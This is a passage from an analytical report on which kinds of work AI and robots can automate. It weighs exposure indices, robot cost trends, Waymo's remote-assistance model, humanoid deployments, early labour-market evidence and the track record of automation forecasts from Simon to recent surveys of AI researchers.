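Schaal published all the scores, so researchers can later test whether machines take over the high-scoring tasks first. Tasks on which the factors conflict, such as driving, would be the most useful for this. The index of Eloundou and colleagues has already passed a test of this kind. Another team compared it with what people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot for and found correlations above 0.7.

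### Thinking, handling and permission

Indices may disagree partly because they combine different obstacles into one number. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give each task three separate scores from 0 to 4, for the judgement it takes, the physical abilities it needs and the rules that restrict AI's part in it. They cite Moravec's paradox as a reason to score judgement and physical ability separately. For example, sorting recycling by hand takes little judgement but awkward handling, while drafting a legal brief takes expert judgement and no handling.

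The score for judgement depends on what a manual for the task would look like. At 0 the task is so obvious that nobody needs a manual, and at 1 a complete manual is possible. At 2 the manual can offer guidelines, but two good workers may still make different choices. At 3 its only possible advice is to consult a specialist. At 4 the worker is writing a new manual for others.

The physical scale starts at 0 with work that someone can do entirely on a computer. Tasks at 1 involve sensing or moving around without touching particular objects. Tasks at 2 involve handling things in a workspace that engineers could fully arrange, and tasks at 3 involve doing so in variable surroundings. Tasks at 4 need perception and movement together in real time, so even a five-second pause would cause failure.

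Repairing a leaking valve is rated 3 and turning a frail patient is rated 4, because a plumber with a wrench on a seized nut can stop to think, while a care assistant who has rolled a patient halfway over can't. GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds before each movement, so it couldn't do tasks rated 4, however well it understood them, unless a faster controller handled the movements.

O*NET often lists two kinds of work as one task, such as "diagnose and repair heating systems". Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga used the database's more detailed list of activities to separate them, which turned 18,796 tasks into 23,850 parts. That is only 5,054 more, so at least 73% of the tasks must have stayed whole. They score the diagnosis 2 for judgement and 0 for physical ability, and the repair 1 for judgement and 3 for physical ability. The 0 may be right for the reasoning in a diagnosis, but it is debatable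 because a repairer often has to open a panel or feel a pipe to get the evidence.

They had language models score every part, then estimated how American workers divide their time. Tasks that need no physical ability, face no serious rules and score no higher than 2 for judgement take up 40.2% of working time. For another 19.6%, the obstacle is professional standards (11.5%), the law (8.0%) or the need for someone who can be morally responsible (0.1%).

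Separate scales also allow for different rates of progress. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect AI's judgement to improve fastest, robots more slowly and rules slowest. The highest obstacle limits each task, so as models get better at reasoning, more of the remaining tasks will be held back by robotics or rules. This gives the lag claim a mechanism, but they wrote it in March 2026, six months before GPT-6 Astra began steering robot arms.

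People may keep doing a task without AI even when none of these obstacles applies. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but people used Anthropic's Claude for only 33%. Anthropic therefore developed a measure called observed exposure. According to Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?*, a job scores higher on this measure if AI could do its tasks, people already use AI for them at work, and a large share of that use is automated.

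### What robots can do, and where

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* rates the same O*NET tasks for robots, which it defines as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. Its most quoted finding is that robots can already do three quarters of the physical work in the United States. That figure depends heavily on where the robot is working, so it may not contradict the idea that the automation of physical work lags.

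Physical work takes up 46% of all working time, and press accounts of the study divide it as follows. The last column shows each share divided by 46%.

| Where today's robots can do the work | Share of all working time | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured settings, such as roads | 1% | 2% |
| Orderly human workplaces, such as warehouses | 10% | 22% |
| Only settings designed for robots, such as some assembly lines | 23% | 50% |
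| Nowhere yet | 12% | 26% |
| All physical work | 46% | 100% |

The first three rows add up to 34% of working time, and 34 ÷ 46 is 74%, or about three quarters. Both figures match Anthropic's summary. In *Physical AI*, an investor's analysis, Palihapitiya (2026) reports that about two thirds of the 34% is in spaces designed for robots, which agrees with 23 ÷ 34, or 68%.

Without the settings designed for robots, the share of physical work that robots can do falls from 74% to 24%. In unstructured settings alone, it is about 2%. The lag claim concerns unstructured settings, so the index supports it. Robots could do half of all physical work only if someone first rebuilt the workplace around them, which few homeowners could do for a single repair. Somebody who read only the headline might wrongly conclude that robots could do most of a plumber's work.

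Driving and warehouse jobs are among the most exposed to robots. Robots can do 97% of the work in packing, according to 최. Nursing and general repair score low. The high score for driving would have surprised Autor, Levy and Murnane, who used truck driving as an example of work that computers would hardly affect. They wrongly assumed that a machine needs explicit rules.

The workers most exposed to robots are more likely to be men and tend to have less education and lower pay. Exposure to language models follows the opposite pattern in Schaal's index, rising with pay. Much of this contrast is the difference between physical and office work. But within physical work, and contrary to the inversion claim, robots are much further along with packing than with nursing, which takes more training.

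Anthropic also estimates that robots or language models could do or speed up about 80% of all work, measured by time. This is a much stronger finding than the 80% in *GPTs are GPTs*, which is the share of workers who might see at least a tenth of their tasks change. The remaining work is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack.

The total allows a rough comparison of mental and physical work. If robots account for 34 of the 80 percentage points, language models alone account for the other 46. Non-physical work fills 54% of working time, so models could affect at most about 85% of it (46 ÷ 54), compared with 74% of physical work for robots. These shares are fairly close, but the ratings behind them may use different standards. Exposure to language models usually means a model can help a worker go faster, whereas exposure to robots means a robot can do the task,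 in most cases only where someone has prepared the setting.

### Able but too expensive

The gap between what robots can do and what they can do cheaply is much larger. Anthropic estimates that robots cost less than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Cost, rather than technical difficulty, therefore explains most of the gap between what robots can do and what they are used for, at least for the tasks and settings in which they already work.

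The 0.3% would rise slowly at first if robots became cheaper. 최 reports the effect of a 20% fall in price, and Palihapitiya reports how far costs would have to fall before robots were cheaper than people for a tenth of American work.

| Fall in the cost of robots | Work for which robots would be cheaper than people |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.8% |
| About 70% | 10% |

According to 최, prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If they continue to fall at that rate, the share will take about 40 years to reach 10%. The figures are consistent, since a fall of 3% a year for 40 years lowers a price by about 70% (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). At the same rate, the 20% fall takes about seven years.

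Palihapitiya writes that in Anthropic's fastest scenario, costs fall up to four times as fast and the share reaches 10% around 2040. To reach 10% in 14 years, costs must fall by an average of about 8% a year. The range from 14 to 40 years comes entirely from different assumptions about costs, so the 40-year figure is better read as what happens if the trend continues than as a prediction.

There is another reason to doubt the trend. Palihapitiya points out that Anthropic's estimate concerns the cost of getting a given amount of work done. A robot that becomes faster or needs less supervision therefore counts as cheaper, even if its price stays the same. Suppose a robot costs $30 an hour and takes three hours to do what a worker paid $25 an hour does in one. The work costs $90 by robot and $25 by hand. If software made the robot four times as fast at the same hourly cost, the work would cost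 $22.50 by robot, less than the worker's pay. A 3.3-fold speedup would be enough to produce the whole 70% fall at once.

Some tasks are harder to speed up than others. Software may shorten the time a robot spends computing its next movement, but nobody can safely turn a frail patient in a third of the time. Cheaper robots would still face the other barriers that Anthropic lists, including limited capabilities, regulations and people's preferences. For example, a patient may prefer a person even if a machine is as gentle and costs half as much.

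### Half a century of robot exposure

Anthropic also looked back over 50 years. Each year, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. At this pace, the share they can't do falls to 36% of its original level in 50 years (0.98⁵⁰). That share is 26% today, so it would have been about 71% in the 1970s. If the pace stayed the same, robots would still be unable to do half of the remaining work in 2060.

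In vision and mathematics, machines improved slowly for decades and then very quickly. This record shows no such jump, but an average over 50 years could hide one. The record also counts a task once a robot can do it in a setting designed for robots, so it can't show whether progress in homes and on building sites was equally steady.

Over the same period, wages and employment fell further in the occupations more exposed to robots. Anthropic's finding gives some reason to think that the index measures something real, and we don't yet have that reason for an index that has only been compared with other indices. But it doesn't show that robots caused the declines. Factory workers with little education, who score highly for exposure to robots, also faced competition from imports and lost union protection during those decades.

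### Models as judges of work

Language models do much of the rating for recent indices, and a person couldn't easily read 19,000 task descriptions with equal care. But a model is given only a sentence or so about each task. In Schaal's study, Google's model scored occupations with "technician" in the title much higher than the other models did, in pharmacies and forests alike, apparently because it gave more weight to that word than to the work itself. Pharmacy technicians were among the five most exposed occupations, which Schaal thought might be an error.

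A person who did the job could correct some of these mistakes, but the people who rate tasks for exposure indices often have little more information about the job than the model has. If a model's scores match theirs, both may simply reflect the same impression of a job such as plumbing. Trials are better evidence because they test whether a robot can do a task, such as putting dishes in a rack.

Task lists also miss work that falls between the listed tasks. A supervisor decides which job can wait, notices that two people have misunderstood each other, and finds someone to cover for a colleague who is ill. O*NET may reduce this to a phrase about coordinating activities. One of Schaal's examples for the models, directing and coordinating a business's production, pricing and sales, received a middling 1 for the algorithmic gap on the grounds that social skills were not the main part of the task.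 Many managers would disagree, and a different score would weaken the finding that management is among the most exposed kinds of work.

An index that weighted registered nurses' 27 tasks equally would count each as less than 4% of the job, but in the 36-hospital study, coordinating care alone took about 20% of the time that nurses spent on nursing practice. Automating a task can also create more coordination work. A hospital that buys a delivery robot needs staff to load it and to find it when it gets stuck, and a task list written before the robot arrived would not include either chore.

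### Ratings that age quickly

Anthropic published the robot index on 30 September 2026, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and based it on how well robots could already do each task. At that time, researchers were only beginning to find out what a general-purpose model could do with a robot arm. GPT-6.2 Astra's progress by late November suggests that the share beyond robots may already have fallen below the index's 12%.

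Costs per completed task can also change faster than a 3% annual trend suggests. On XDOF's tests with real robots, GPT-6 Astra needed about 5.1 attempts for each success, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, needed about 2.4. If the cost of an attempt stayed the same and failures did no damage, the cost of a success roughly halved. These results come from a single set of laboratory tasks, and a robot that fails more often than it succeeds is still useless to most employers. But past prices of industrial robots don't reflect gains of this sort.

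General-purpose models may also reduce the labour needed to set up a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of employees who weren't roboticists to carry out tasks with a four-legged robot. The company's best model at the time could not connect to the robot on its own. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. Without human help, it was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team on the tasks the teams had completed. They warn that this is far from solving robotics, and a robot that is easy to program may still be unable to do the job. But an employer who needs fewer engineers to install a robot pays less for each hour of its work.

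Indices of exposure to language models also go out of date. In March 2026 Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga placed the limit of what AI could do at contextual judgement, one level below expert synthesis, although they thought the best models' mathematics was already consistent with the higher level. Models could then solve 38% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, and six months later GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. Moving the limit up one level would add tasks such as drafting legal briefs to the 40.2% already within it, unless rules prevented it.

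An index of exposure to language models is cheap to update. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that reclassifying every task with new models would cost less than $100. Updating the ratings for robots takes longer, because people have to try the tasks with real machines before scoring them.

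## Machines in use and the labour market so far

Exposure ratings estimate what machines could do. Paid use is better evidence about economic difficulty, because paying customers have to put up with the failures. Taxi driving is the clearest case of robots taking over a job in an unstructured setting. Most other working robots are in warehouses and factories, while people now use language models in nearly every kind of office.

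### Taxis without drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operated in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September its cars completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data analysed by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

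People still help the cars. When the software can't interpret a situation, it sends a question to a remote agent, whose advice it can accept or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, when the fleet had 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and a specially trained American team deals with collisions, the police and towing. Between July and September, the cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or about once every 206 miles.

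This still saves a lot of labour. To keep 70 agents on duty around the clock, Waymo needs about 294 people working 40 hours a week (70 × 168 ÷ 40). Its cars were giving 400,000 rides a week in February. If a human driver gives two rides an hour, the same service would take 5,000 drivers working the same hours. The comparison leaves out the people who clean, charge, repair and tow the cars, but Waymo would have to employ thousands more of them to cancel the difference.

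It is less clear whether a driverless taxi is cheaper than one with a driver. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. These figures also cover other businesses, and an expanding company spends money well before it earns any. But empty cars cost money to run, and Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger that quarter, up from 41.1% in the previous one.

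### Why driving came before plumbing

Driving is physical work, and Anthropic's robot index classifies roads as an unstructured setting. Someone who sorted jobs into mental and physical would have expected taxi driving and plumbing to be automated at about the same time.

Developers of driverless cars start with hardware that already works. The software has to control only the steering, accelerator and brakes, far less than a hand with two dozen degrees of freedom. The same car can also be used in every city. Driving data is easy to collect because a car with cameras can record a person's driving during ordinary trips, and nobody has to reset the street afterwards.

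The most important difference may be that a well-driven car touches nothing but the road. A driving simulator therefore mostly has to get shapes, positions and speeds right, and can largely ignore the friction and squashed rubber that make a simulated nut so unlike a real one. When its software can't handle a situation, a car can also usually slow down, stop and request advice, which a machine that has rolled a patient halfway over can't do.

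Even with these advantages, driving took a long time to automate. Google's engineers began testing on public roads in 2009, and by the end of 2010 their cars had completed ten difficult routes of 100 miles each. Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. Much of the delay was due to rare failures. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so 1,000 miles without an accident do not show that a car is safe enough. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as people. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet, which was driving four million miles a week in February 2026, would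 need 69 weeks.

Robots in care homes would face the same problem. To be 95% sure that turning a patient in bed caused a serious injury less than once in a million turns, a regulator would need to see about three million turns without one. Ten robots, each turning ten patients every two hours, would make 1,200 turns a day and take almost seven years. A thousand robots could finish in under a month, but no care home would accept that many before the test was complete.

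Taxis are therefore evidence against a simple split between mental and physical work, and they fit fairly well with an explanation based on data, physical contact and the consequences of failure. I would not conclude much more from a single occupation, since driving also attracted more investment than almost any other use of robots.

### Warehouses and humanoids

Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, when it employed about 1.5 million people. Many of the robots are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves of goods across a floor closed to people. At the edge of the floor, a worker takes the right item off the shelf. Amazon designed the building so that the robots would need neither hands nor much judgement, and it left most of the picking to people. Few robots yet rely on large learned models. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists a new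 Amazon model running on 500 robots in December 2026, about 0.05% of the million announced in 2025.

Humanoid robots are meant to fit into existing workplaces. Brady (2026) reports in *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* that GXO, a logistics company with 150,000 employees, is running pilots with five humanoid makers. Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, told Brady that hands were a big focus, and he valued robots' new ability to spread their fingers more than record-breaking sprints.

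GXO's longest trial uses Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics. Koetsier's *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (2026) reports that Digit has worked at a warehouse in Georgia since June 2024 and has moved more than 100,000 totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods. That is about 120 totes a day over some 28 months, or an hour's work for a person moving two a minute. The real rate may be higher, since 100,000 is a minimum and neither company has published how many hours the robots worked. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor's analysis, cites Agility's own slides as showing three robots at GXO and puts Agility's total revenue for the first half of 2026 at $174,362. Kelleher has said that GXO's humanoids do not yet pay for themselves and probably won't for a couple of years.

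GXO is nevertheless renting more of them for two further warehouses from early 2027. It has also signed an agreement with another maker, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 robots over four years, subject to successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). A repeat order is a better sign than a video, but most of the robots in these announcements have not started work.

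Sales figures for humanoid robots can overstate their use for labour, because most buyers want them for other purposes. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. The shares below come from 杨 (2026), *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, a Chinese news report on the count.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
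| Entertainment, education, research and data collection | Over 60% | 14,000 |
| Guiding visitors and shoppers | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

So about 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses in six months. By the end of September, global humanoid shipments for the year had passed 38,000, but parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth (东方财富网, *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). A man in Hangzhou who rents out humanoids for exhibitions and marriage proposals at 3,000 yuan ($443) a day told CNN that they were "basically oversized toys" (*Chinese robots have captivated the world*, 2026).

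At a centre in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou, a dozen trainers in headsets teach humanoid robots to sort crates and package noodles by guiding them through the movements. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement and an experienced one 50, according to a Reuters report, *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). Reuters visited in April, before general-purpose models could steer a robot arm, so this training method may prove unnecessary. Factories have had better results with narrow jobs. Nexithon Technologies describes a robot that completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial and shortened the cycle for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9.

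### Where people use language models

Language models have reached many more workers, though they too do much less than they could. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, from March 2026, gives a task full weight if workers delegate it entirely to Claude and half weight if they do it with Claude.

Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry workers score 67%. In computer and mathematical occupations, part of the gap between actual use (33%) and feasible use (94%) comes from how use is measured. Tasks that people do alongside Claude count for half, so if people worked this way on every feasible task, the score would be only about 47%. The measure also leaves out people who use other companies' models. But the half weighting alone can't explain the whole gap, and Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, special software and the need for a person to check the results also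 slow adoption.

At the other end, 30% of workers score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers. Before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than those scoring zero and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. This is roughly the order that Moravec's paradox would suggest, but it is only weak support for the paradox, since a chatbot can't do physical work like dishwashing and such jobs wouldn't be expected to appear in Claude's records.

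### What has happened to jobs

Industrial robots give some idea of how automation affects employment once the machines pay for themselves. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Places with many car factories were more exposed, because car makers bought a large share of the robots. To separate the effect of robots from other problems specific to the United States, they used data on how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60% of adults work, there are about 1,670 adults for every thousand workers, so a fall of 0.2 percentage points means roughly three fewer jobs per robot.

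Other economists disagree. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries over much the same period and found higher productivity but no clear fall in total employment. The best-known estimate of how robots had affected American jobs by 2007 did not appear in a journal until 2020.

The most discussed evidence on language models concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. More experienced people in the same occupations kept their jobs. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suspect that models replace the book learning graduates bring more easily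 than the tacit knowledge people pick up at work.

Anthropic, which reports the study's estimates as 6% to 16%, looked for the same effect in a government survey. It found that young people were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result is only just statistically significant. Older workers showed no such fall. Unemployment among young people in those occupations did not rise. Some who were not hired may have stayed in the jobs they had, found work elsewhere or gone back to university.

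The timing makes the cause hard to establish. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during a steep rise in interest rates and just as technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree. The decline remained when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues left out technology firms and compared workers within the same firm. The within-firm comparison accounts for shocks that affect everyone in a firm equally, but it doesn't rule out that firms short of money stop recruiting junior analysts before receptionists. Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab, who tracked the mix of occupations across the whole economy, had found nothing unusual as of late 2025.

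Unemployment has not risen noticeably among exposed workers of all ages taken together, either. Anthropic estimates that its method would detect a difference of about one percentage point between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure. The method should therefore detect a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, but not a slow loss of a few jobs in a thousand. The overall American unemployment rate was 4.1% in July 2026, according to Brady, down from 4.5% the previous November.

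### Plumbers, electricians and carers

If AI were already making manual skill relatively scarce, pay in the manual trades should be rising faster than pay in general. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys pay every May, and its 2022 survey came six months before ChatGPT was released. The last column gives the bureau's 2025 employment projections.

| Occupation | Median pay, 2022 | Median pay, 2024 | Change | Projected jobs growth, 2024–2034 |
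|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | $46,310 | $49,500 | 6.9% | 3% |
| Plumbers | $60,090 | $62,970 | 4.8% | 4% |
| Electricians | $60,240 | $62,350 | 3.5% | 9% |
| Home health and personal care aides | $30,180 | $34,900 | 15.6% | 17% |

Plumbers' and electricians' pay fell slightly behind. Care aides did much better, and nursing assistants' median pay also rose, from about $19 an hour in 2024 to $20.32 in 2025. But an ageing population and a shortage of carers after the pandemic would explain these gains without AI. The bureau won't publish 2026 pay by occupation until 2027, so these figures can't reflect this autumn's models.

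Later figures may be no easier to interpret. Data centres need electricians and pipefitters, so an AI boom can raise demand for manual trades through construction alone. If school-leavers train as plumbers instead of pursuing office careers, plumbers' pay could fall even if no plumbing has been automated.

Steady demand for plumbers also doesn't show how soon robots will be able to do their work. A forecaster who expects a competent robot plumber in 2030 and one who expects it in 2060 would both predict that firms in 2026 employ about as many plumbers as before, so the number of plumbers gives no reason to prefer either forecast. A few firms selling plumbing repairs done by robots at a profit, with an insurer willing to cover water damage, would be much better evidence.

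### How long adoption takes

Narayanan argues that forecasters worry too much about when a capability will arrive, because even breakthrough technologies take decades to change the economy. AI as Normal Technology notes that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years before its cars became a common sight.

The factory case illustrates why a better machine may not help at first. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Early buyers of electric motors often just replaced the engine and kept the shaft. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which many did only when they built a new factory.

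The rapid spread of language models is consistent with the argument, because people can use them without reorganising their work. Google launched its chatbot in March 2023, and by October 2026 the Gemini app had a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). People already had phones and internet connections, so the app spread faster than motors did in factories. But user counts, like counts of factories that had bought a motor, don't measure how much the work has changed. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter counts as a user, even if the firm is organised exactly as it was in 2022. The 33% and 94% for computer occupations suggest that changing the work is slower than opening an app, even among the people best placed to do it.

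The Waymo example is weaker than it looks, because for most of those 15 years there was no finished product to adopt. Once there was one, growth was quick. Waymo had 3,000 cars in February 2026, and if it meets its target for the end of 2027, the fleet will have grown almost sevenfold in under two years. Narayanan may still be right about the total time from first demonstration to widespread use, but a forecaster needs to know how much of the invention and adoption remains. For language models, the invention is largely done, but the reorganisation of work has barely begun.

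The main obstacle to using humanoid robots is still that they don't work well enough. Agility designed its Oregon factory to build up to 10,000 robots a year, but by November 2026 the company had built about ten of its latest model.

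## Forecasts of automation and how they fared

When Agility built a factory to make 10,000 robots a year, it was making a forecast, which hasn't come true yet. People have been forecasting automation for nearly seventy years, so many of the predicted dates have passed. Their record is most useful for testing their methods.

### Deadlines that passed

In 1958 Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a person can do within twenty years, by 1985. This was later than the deadline in his 1960 essay, which had allowed well under twenty-five years. More than forty years after 1985, no commercial robot replaces valves under unfamiliar sinks.

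Programs had proved theorems and played passable checkers, so Simon expected that further work of the same kind would automate the rest of human work. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, later called this reasoning the first-step fallacy. The first success may come on the easiest task, and if so, it is weak evidence of how far away the others are.

Forecasts of household robots have done no better. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected published predictions and plotted their target dates against the years they were made. They summarise the pattern as "always about a decade away". In one of these predictions, quoted in *Time* in 1983, a financial analyst expected home robots to start selling in earnest in about ten years. In 2005 South Korea's information minister expected every Korean household to have a robot by 2020. Robot vacuum cleaners did reach tens of millions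 of homes worldwide, but they do only one chore, on flat floors.

This record is a reason to distrust the forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about whether household robots will arrive. Suppose a forecaster knew only that general-purpose household robots had failed to arrive in the 43 years since 1983. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet, gives a chance of 10 ÷ (43 + 1 + 10), or about 19%, that they will arrive in the next ten years, which is low but not negligible.

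The predictions continue. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang claimed in January that humanoid robots would match human ability this year. With less than four weeks of the year left, the best model completes about 40% of XDOF's tasks on real robots. Elon Musk thinks Tesla could sell its Optimus robot to the public by the end of 2027. Huang and Musk both sell products whose value depends on such forecasts. The bank Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050.

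Some sceptical forecasts have also become outdated quickly. *Robot-Use Agents* describes a view, common among researchers until recently, that language models might help robots plan but could not fully control them, because the models were too slow, understood space poorly and had a weak grasp of cause and effect. GPT-6 Astra's results have undermined the last two reasons, but the models are still too slow.

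### The 47 per cent

The most quoted forecast of automation is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They began with a workshop at Oxford, where machine learning experts considered 70 occupations. The experts marked an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if they thought it couldn't. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

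Frey and Osborne then assumed that three bottlenecks would hold automation back, and chose nine O*NET ratings to measure them.

| Bottleneck | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

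An algorithm learned how the experts' labels varied with the nine ratings and estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do these jobs within "a decade or two".

The probability measures how confident the algorithm was that the experts would have labelled an occupation automatable, not the chance that the job will disappear by some date. When Frey and Osborne trained the algorithm on half the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest, it ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one almost 90% of the time, but this shows only that it could imitate the experts. Later writers often left out these qualifications. For example, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, summarises the result as suggesting that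 close to half of human jobs could be automated in the coming decades.

The figure also depends on assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used survey data on what individual workers did. Many people in occupations rated as high-risk did some tasks that were hard to automate, and the estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9%.

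In December 2026 it is possible to check some of the rankings.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 4% | Models write fluent prose |
| Software developers | 4% | Programmers lead Anthropic's measure of actual AI use |
| Mathematicians | 5% | Models prove famous conjectures |
| Graphic designers | 8% | Image generators are in everyday use |
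| Plumbers | 35% | Robots can do little repair work |
| Dishwashers | 77% | In a simulated test, models racked five dishes in 90 attempts |
| Taxi drivers | 89% | Driverless taxis operate in 15 American cities |
| Roofers | 90% | Still manual |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | Still mostly manual |

Language models now do a good deal of the creative work that Frey and Osborne had assumed would resist computers. Their forecast for taxi drivers was a success, particularly since many economists had thought driving was safe from computers. Their forecasts for telemarketing and data entry, which they each gave a 99% probability of automation, were plausibly right too.

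The forecasts for dishwashers, roofers and cooks were wrong for a different reason. Frey and Osborne did count dexterity as a bottleneck, but the O*NET data they used rate it by how hard a task is for people. O*NET's example of low manual dexterity is screwing in a light bulb, and its example of high dexterity is open-heart surgery. A job that most adults can do therefore gets a low rating, which raised the algorithm's estimate that a machine could do it. Human intuitions of difficulty thus entered the forecast through the data, even though Frey and Osborne knew that robots had trouble with manipulation.

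For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of a news website in early 2017 which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation. The experts expected fewer of the occupations to be at risk than the readers did. They also expected machines to match people at most jobs in the 2060s, while the readers expected this in 2039. The experts' caution looks sensible for roofers and cooks, but it would have been a mistake for mathematicians.

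### Laundry before theorems

Surveys of AI researchers show this mistake more clearly, because some asked for dates for particular tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a repeat of the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The researchers collectively gave each task an even chance of being feasible by the date shown below.

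| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | By 2033 | Robots fold some laundry, slowly |
| Assemble any LEGO set from instructions | 2024 | – | Not met |
| Install the wiring in a new home | – | 2040 | Not met |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2050 | – | Met by 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2045 | Largely met in 2026 |
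| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | – | 2050 | Met in 2026, with a mathematician's help |

In 2016 AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry 38 years before machines could prove publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. By October 2023 the researchers had used ChatGPT for almost a year, and they still expected a robot to wire a house five years before a program could prove such a theorem. Although they were specialists, and many must have heard of Moravec's paradox, they gave roughly the same order a layperson would have given.

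Their answers about whole occupations follow the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked for a job that machines would be among the last to take over, the most common answer was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Researchers, like people in other occupations, may know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's.

The forecasts may have been better than this record suggests, for several reasons. The 2016 question about theorems also required a machine to choose which theorems to prove, routinely and without help, and people still choose most of the problems. A median date of 2059 leaves room for an earlier arrival, so a single miss would prove little. The table shows three misses, but they probably count as one, since the same few advances in language models produced them all. In the surveys, "feasible" meant that one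 of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to, so it is possible that some laboratory could have built a fast laundry-folder by 2022 but chose not to.

The forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 half the researchers gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date for an even chance from 2047 to 2116. Wording is less likely to explain why the researchers ordered laundry and theorems as they did, because the questions about the two took the same form.

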